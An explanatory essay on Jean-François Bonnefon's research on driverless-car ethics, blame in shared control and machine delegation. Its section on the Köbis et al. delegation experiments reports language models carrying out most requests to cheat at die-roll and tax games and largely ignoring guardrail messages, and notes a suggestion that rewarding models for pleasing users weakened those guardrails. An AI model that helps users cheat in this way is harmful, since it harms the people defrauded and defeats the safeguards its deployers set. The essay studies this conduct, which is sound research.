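Researchers can meet part of the objection by asking about policies directly, as Bigman and Gray did when they asked how to program cars. Most people then chose to treat all ages equally, much as Jaques would want. But a narrow majority in study 2 still preferred to spare law-abiding people over jaywalkers. Jaques would rather make streets safer with guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines than decide whom a car should hit, and might leave the remaining cases to chance.

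### Uncertain risks

Real cars also have far less information than the Moral Machine gave its users. LaCroix recalls the driverless test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. A system that makes this mistake is unlikely to be able to distinguish a doctor from an executive. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the trolley problem distracts people from how the cars work and from the ethical questions they really raise.

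Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, including Bonnefon, answered several such criticisms in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020). They agreed that these crashes are very unlikely, but argued that a single one could badly damage public trust. They defended simple scenarios as controlled experiments that isolate preferences the details of a realistic crash would obscure. They also reported that their surveys had found no sign that exposure to the dilemmas put people off driverless cars.

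Their best argument is that ordinary driving contains the same conflict in a less visible form. A car travelling between a truck and a cyclist has to decide how much room to give each. Moving away from the truck protects its passengers and endangers the cyclist. Each shift in risk is tiny, but over millions of miles the shifts determine who dies. Awad and colleagues illustrated this "statistical trolley problem" with invented figures:

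| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Programs A and B both save 80 lives, so engineers can't choose between them by counting deaths. Program A cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%. Program B cuts passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%, so almost all the benefit goes to people inside cars. Engineers face this choice even if a car can't recognise anyone's age or job. The Moral Machine can do little to settle it. Awad and colleagues conceded that their data don't solve this statistical problem and offer only a starting point for experiments on it.

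### What Bonnefon would do with the answers

In the same paper, Bonnefon and his co-authors said that ethical trade-offs should be "left to policy experts, rather than resolved by referendum". They wanted the experts to know the public's views, so that the experts could accommodate those views or prepare to explain why they won't. They added that the Moral Machine responses are not enough on their own to inform how cars are programmed.

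Most of the criticism of voting systems doesn't apply to this position, but public opinion would have more than an advisory role in one case, since Awad and colleagues said that experts who can't agree may use public preferences to break the tie. The experts would then be relying on surveys for the questions they found hardest, so how those surveys measure preferences matters a great deal. On age, the answer could depend on whether the survey let people choose to treat young and old equally.

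Their forecasts of public anger need similar care. They suggested that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Yet users in all five countries preferred, on average, to spare the law-abiding. The preference was weaker in some countries than in others, but that is not evidence that the rule would anger people there.

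Germany's 2017 ethics code shows how experts can depart from the Moral Machine results. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the code begins with safety, allowing automated systems to be licensed only if they promise at least to reduce harm. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the public does. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Awad and colleagues presented age as a key disagreement between the experts and the public. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the gap is smaller, and that a government could defend the ban to most people by asking them about equal treatment.

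Germany's 2021 driverless-car law made part of the code legally binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid ranking passengers' lives above those of people outside the car. That rules out the self-protective car of the 2016 surveys, at least if it always puts its passengers first.

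The European Commission expert group that Bonnefon chaired addressed the statistical problem in its 2020 report. It recommended managing dilemmas through principles for distributing risk, instead of a list of whom to save. The group argued that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it follows from how the car distributes risk throughout its driving to improve safety and equality between categories of road user. It gave cyclists and pedestrians particular attention because they are more exposed to harm, which is different from ranking individuals by age or status.

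Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver in American and Chinese cities, and developers of self-driving cars have generally shown little interest in choosing whom a car should hit. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, said in 2016 that the answer to such crash dilemmas is almost always to brake. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, defends braking over swerving as the default in a crash. He is responding to a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who want regulators to combine public opinion with moral theory. Hölzer doubts that philosophers have justified redirecting harm onto someone else, and notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to develop the trolley problem, eventually gave up her view that a bystander may turn the trolley.

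Always braking in lane is easier to program and test, and it doesn't require the car to classify people. It would also largely satisfy the public's wish for equal treatment. But a car that does this will sometimes hit five people when it could have swerved and hit one, and saving the larger number is the preference that held up under every method. Bonnefon proposes using the public's answers to identify which choices regulators would have to explain, and adopting this default would be one of them.

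## Experiments on how people and machines behave together

In the 2016 surveys and the Moral Machine, people judged what machines should do. Bonnefon has also studied what machines do in practice, and how people act when they share control with a machine or give it instructions. Rahwan, Cebrian and 21 colleagues, including Bonnefon and Shariff, set out a programme for such research in *Machine behaviour* (2019). They wanted scientists to study AI systems as ethologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on them where they operate. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the idea came from wondering why his friend Iain Couzin, an expert on animal behaviour, wasn't studying online bots.

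### Studying machines as ethologists study animals

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, asked four questions about animal behaviour: what produces it, how the individual acquires it, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues asked the same questions about machines.

A driverless car can illustrate all four. The mechanism behind a lane change includes the driving algorithm and the accuracy of the car's sensors and steering. The behaviour develops as engineers choose a design and training data and send the car updates. Its function is what it does for the people who build, buy or use the car, since developers copy whatever succeeds. The article cites the 2016 surveys here because cars that don't put passengers first will sell less if buyers avoid them. Evolution covers what the car inherits from earlier designs,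 such as shared code for detecting objects.

Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. With a single machine, they might test whether an algorithm that predicts reoffending for parole decisions behaves unexpectedly when it assesses people unlike those in its training data. With groups of machines, they might study trading programs, which react to one another faster than any human can and have contributed to flash crashes (sudden collapses in market prices). With people and machines together, they might ask whether dating algorithms change which people become couples.

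One objection to the comparison with animals is that people write the code for these machines, so researchers could read it instead of watching how the machines behave. Rahwan and colleagues answer that companies keep much of the most widely used code secret. Even full access may not let anyone predict what a system will do once it has learned from data and started to interact with other systems. They concede that machines evolve very differently from animals. Most animals inherit traits once, from two parents, whereas a designer can borrow from many earlier programs, and one software update can change millions of cars. A company can also drop an inherited behaviour as soon as a regulator objects. Evolution is therefore the weakest part of the analogy, but Bonnefon's own experiments don't depend on that part.

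### Blame when a human and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues, including Bonnefon, asked in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) whom people blame when a car under shared control kills a pedestrian. Each imaginary car had a main driver and a standby driver who could take over. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the human stands by.

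In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 786 Americans to read about one of four cars, which covered every combination of human and machine as main driver and standby driver. Each participant read about two crashes. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian, so only the standby driver made a mistake. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

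When only the standby driver erred, participants blamed a machine with a human partner (84) about as much as a human with a machine partner (87). When both drivers erred, the ratings were as follows:

| Main driver | Standby driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

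Participants blamed humans about equally whether their partner was a human or a machine. But participants blamed a machine 10 to 15 points less when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine that behaved identically.

It is still uncertain why people blamed the machine less than the human when both made mistakes. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was a worse driver doesn't explain the difference. Research on how people explain events suggests that they prefer a voluntary act to a physical cause, and a human's mistake gives them one to blame. That would fit the results, because the machine was not blamed less when its human partner had done nothing wrong. The researchers also suggested that people may be unsure what blaming a machine means.

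The size of the effect varied widely. The 2020 journal version added a study with mock newspaper articles, in which 375 people blamed the human about 11 points more than the machine. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was less than 3 points. The researchers warned that juries might go easy on carmakers, who would then have too little reason to improve their cars. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan said that top-down safety regulation might be needed. There are good reasons for such regulation, but a 3-point gap among people reading a short story is weak evidence about what jurors would decide after hearing a full case.

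Other studies suggest that a human driver's presence affects blame more than any general leniency towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed a machine driving alone more than a human who made the same mistake. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people hold drivers primarily responsible, even though drivers have difficulty taking over at a moment's notice. In his *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* (2025), Bonnefon describes a worrying result from Arnestad and colleagues, who found that the option of taking manual control reduced blame for the machine even when the driver couldn't have regained control in time. A carmaker could therefore shift blame onto its customers by adding a manual mode that is useless in an emergency.

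### Cheating through a machine

In the same editorial, Bonnefon asks whether living with intelligent machines could change people's morality. He cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which people who had seen a machine act unfairly became less willing to help others than people who had seen a human act unfairly.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied machine delegation, which means having a machine carry out a task on one's behalf. The eight authors include Bonnefon, Zoe Rahwan and Iyad Rahwan. They suspected that delegation would encourage cheating because people might ask for more of it and machines might carry out requests that a human would refuse.

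Most of their 13 experiments used a die-roll game. Each player saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the number after each one and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and a player who always reported a six earned 60.

In study 1, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four methods:

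| Method | What the person did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

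In study 2 (801 people), participants in the three delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half used it under each method, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in study 1.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort people feel when lying makes them look like cheats, to themselves or to others. A person writing rules has to spell out the lie, such as by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. Someone who only turns a dial towards profit never has to state a lie, and can think of the details as the machine's doing.

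Vagueness doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Those rules spell out the lie completely, so handing the act to a machine may itself encourage some cheating. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the moral-cost explanation rests on what people did under each method, without direct evidence of how they felt.

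The figure of 15% depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted only one end of the dial as honest, so one in seven people (14%) who set it at random would have seemed honest. But random settings would also have put only 14% of people at the "maximize profit" end. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated fully, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. That is at least 28% of the group, so many people chose profit deliberately. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

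### Human agents refuse more often

The later experiments used large language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. In study 3, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, without knowing whether each instruction was meant for a human or a machine. These agents could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

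The writers didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. By their own account, about a quarter of all instructions called for some cheating, close to the rate under explicit rules. The agents' responses to these instructions differed much more. According to the institute's press release, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%. Both almost always followed honest instructions.

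Of the 390 writers, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully. At those rates, GPT-4 would carry out about 51 of the 55 requests and human agents about 23. Replacing the human agents with machines would therefore more than double the amount of full cheating, even if nobody asked for more of it.

Study 4 repeated the test with a tax game. After excluding suspected bots and people whose instructions made no sense, the researchers had 695 writers, who earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. The Red Cross received 35% of whatever they declared. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the requests to cheat fully by declaring no income, and the 869 human agents carried out 26%. This time the writers did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

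### What guardrails changed

Köbis and colleagues then tested guardrails, short messages meant to stop the models from cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting the die is dishonest. The strictest read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, which the company deploying a model writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's own instruction.

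The researchers tested four models in January 2025: GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from 2024. Without a guardrail, Llama carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and the other three each carried out 98%. GPT-4 refused most of these requests under any of the six combinations of guardrail message and position. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under five of the six combinations, and only the strict ban at the end of the user's instruction stopped them. In the tax game, guardrails at the end of the instruction worked better, except with Llama.

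The most effective guardrail, a ban on cheating written for the specific task, is the least practical because people who want a machine to cheat won't add one to their own requests. A company would have to write a ban for every task and attach it automatically. The researchers suggested that guardrails worked less well on the newer models because training had rewarded those models for pleasing users, but they didn't test this. GPT-4 differs from its successors in many other ways, and a comparison with only one older model can't establish a trend. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these percentages can't be applied to models in late 2026.

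The finding about people will probably hold longer than the finding about any particular model, because it concerns how people give instructions. But the participants were Americans playing for small sums, and larger sums could tempt people more or make them more careful. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know what the machine will do, and always letting people do the task themselves. In both study 3 and study 4, 74% of the writers said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

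### Moral Machine dilemmas for language models

Researchers have also given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), they generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied the same nine features. Standard models answered all of them, and slower models that reason before answering took the first 5,000. The researchers calculated each model's AMCE for every feature, just as the Moral Machine team had done for people, and combined the differences into one number:

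distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences between the model's AMCE and the human AMCE)

A small distance means that a model's average choices resemble those of the website's users, but it doesn't show which features they differ on. A model that matched people on eight features but had no preference about age would have a distance of 0.49, the human AMCE for age. A second model that differed from people by about 0.16 on every feature would have the same distance. On age, the first model would be closer to Germany's ethics code and to most of Bigman and Gray's participants, so a greater distance from the human answers is not always a fault.

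The answers can also depend on how researchers obtain them. For *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers trained language models to follow different moral preferences and then compared their answers with the human ones. In early tests, models often refused to answer the dilemmas because of their safety training. The website's users had to make a choice before they could continue the game, so there is no obvious counterpart among them to a model that would normally refuse.

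The guardrail experiments suggest that even a stable set of answers would reveal little about how a model acts. GPT-4 wrote the general reminder by summarising the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim for their models, yet the three newer models mostly went on cheating at the die-roll game after receiving it. A single sentence in the right place then changed their behaviour. A useful test of moral judgment would therefore reword each dilemma several ways and give the model a task in which it could act on its answer.

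### Experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet

Bonnefon and his colleagues began asking people which kind of driverless car they would choose before anyone could buy one. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) defend this approach, which they call science fiction science. Researchers place people in controlled simulations of a future technology and measure how they respond. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon want to escape the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects.

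They concede that such experiments can't be valid in the usual sense, because the world being studied doesn't exist and may never. They identify three dangers. Participants may fail to predict how they would feel and act in an unfamiliar future. The technology may turn out differently from the version in the experiment, as happened with surveys twenty years ago about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

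For the first danger, the authors recommend making the simulation more realistic. Studies of driverless-car dilemmas have already moved from written stories to the Moral Machine's pictures and then to virtual reality. Experimenters can also use mock apps, or robots controlled by a hidden person. The authors admit that greater realism does little about the other two dangers and may push participants towards the experimenters' own idea of the future. For those dangers, they recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small-scale prototype, effects that would appear quickly, and moderate changes. They add that researchers should avoid giving policymakers a false sense of precision.

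The car studies meet these conditions fairly well. Prototypes were already driving on public roads in 2015, and experiments can measure a person's first reaction to a car's crash rule. But the second danger applies to the Moral Machine in particular, because its car is so unlike the ones engineers have built. Virtual reality would make the imaginary car more vivid, but no closer to the real one.

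Rahwan and colleagues consider it a success that their studies started a public debate and informed recommendations and laws before the cars were on sale. But a survey can influence a law and still be wrong about how people will behave. The delegation experiments have less of this problem because their participants earned real money and the language models already existed, although the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 2* also lists them as science fiction science. The 2016 forecast that buyers would reject utilitarian cars still needs a similar test, with real cars that follow different crash rules and customers who know which rule they are paying for.
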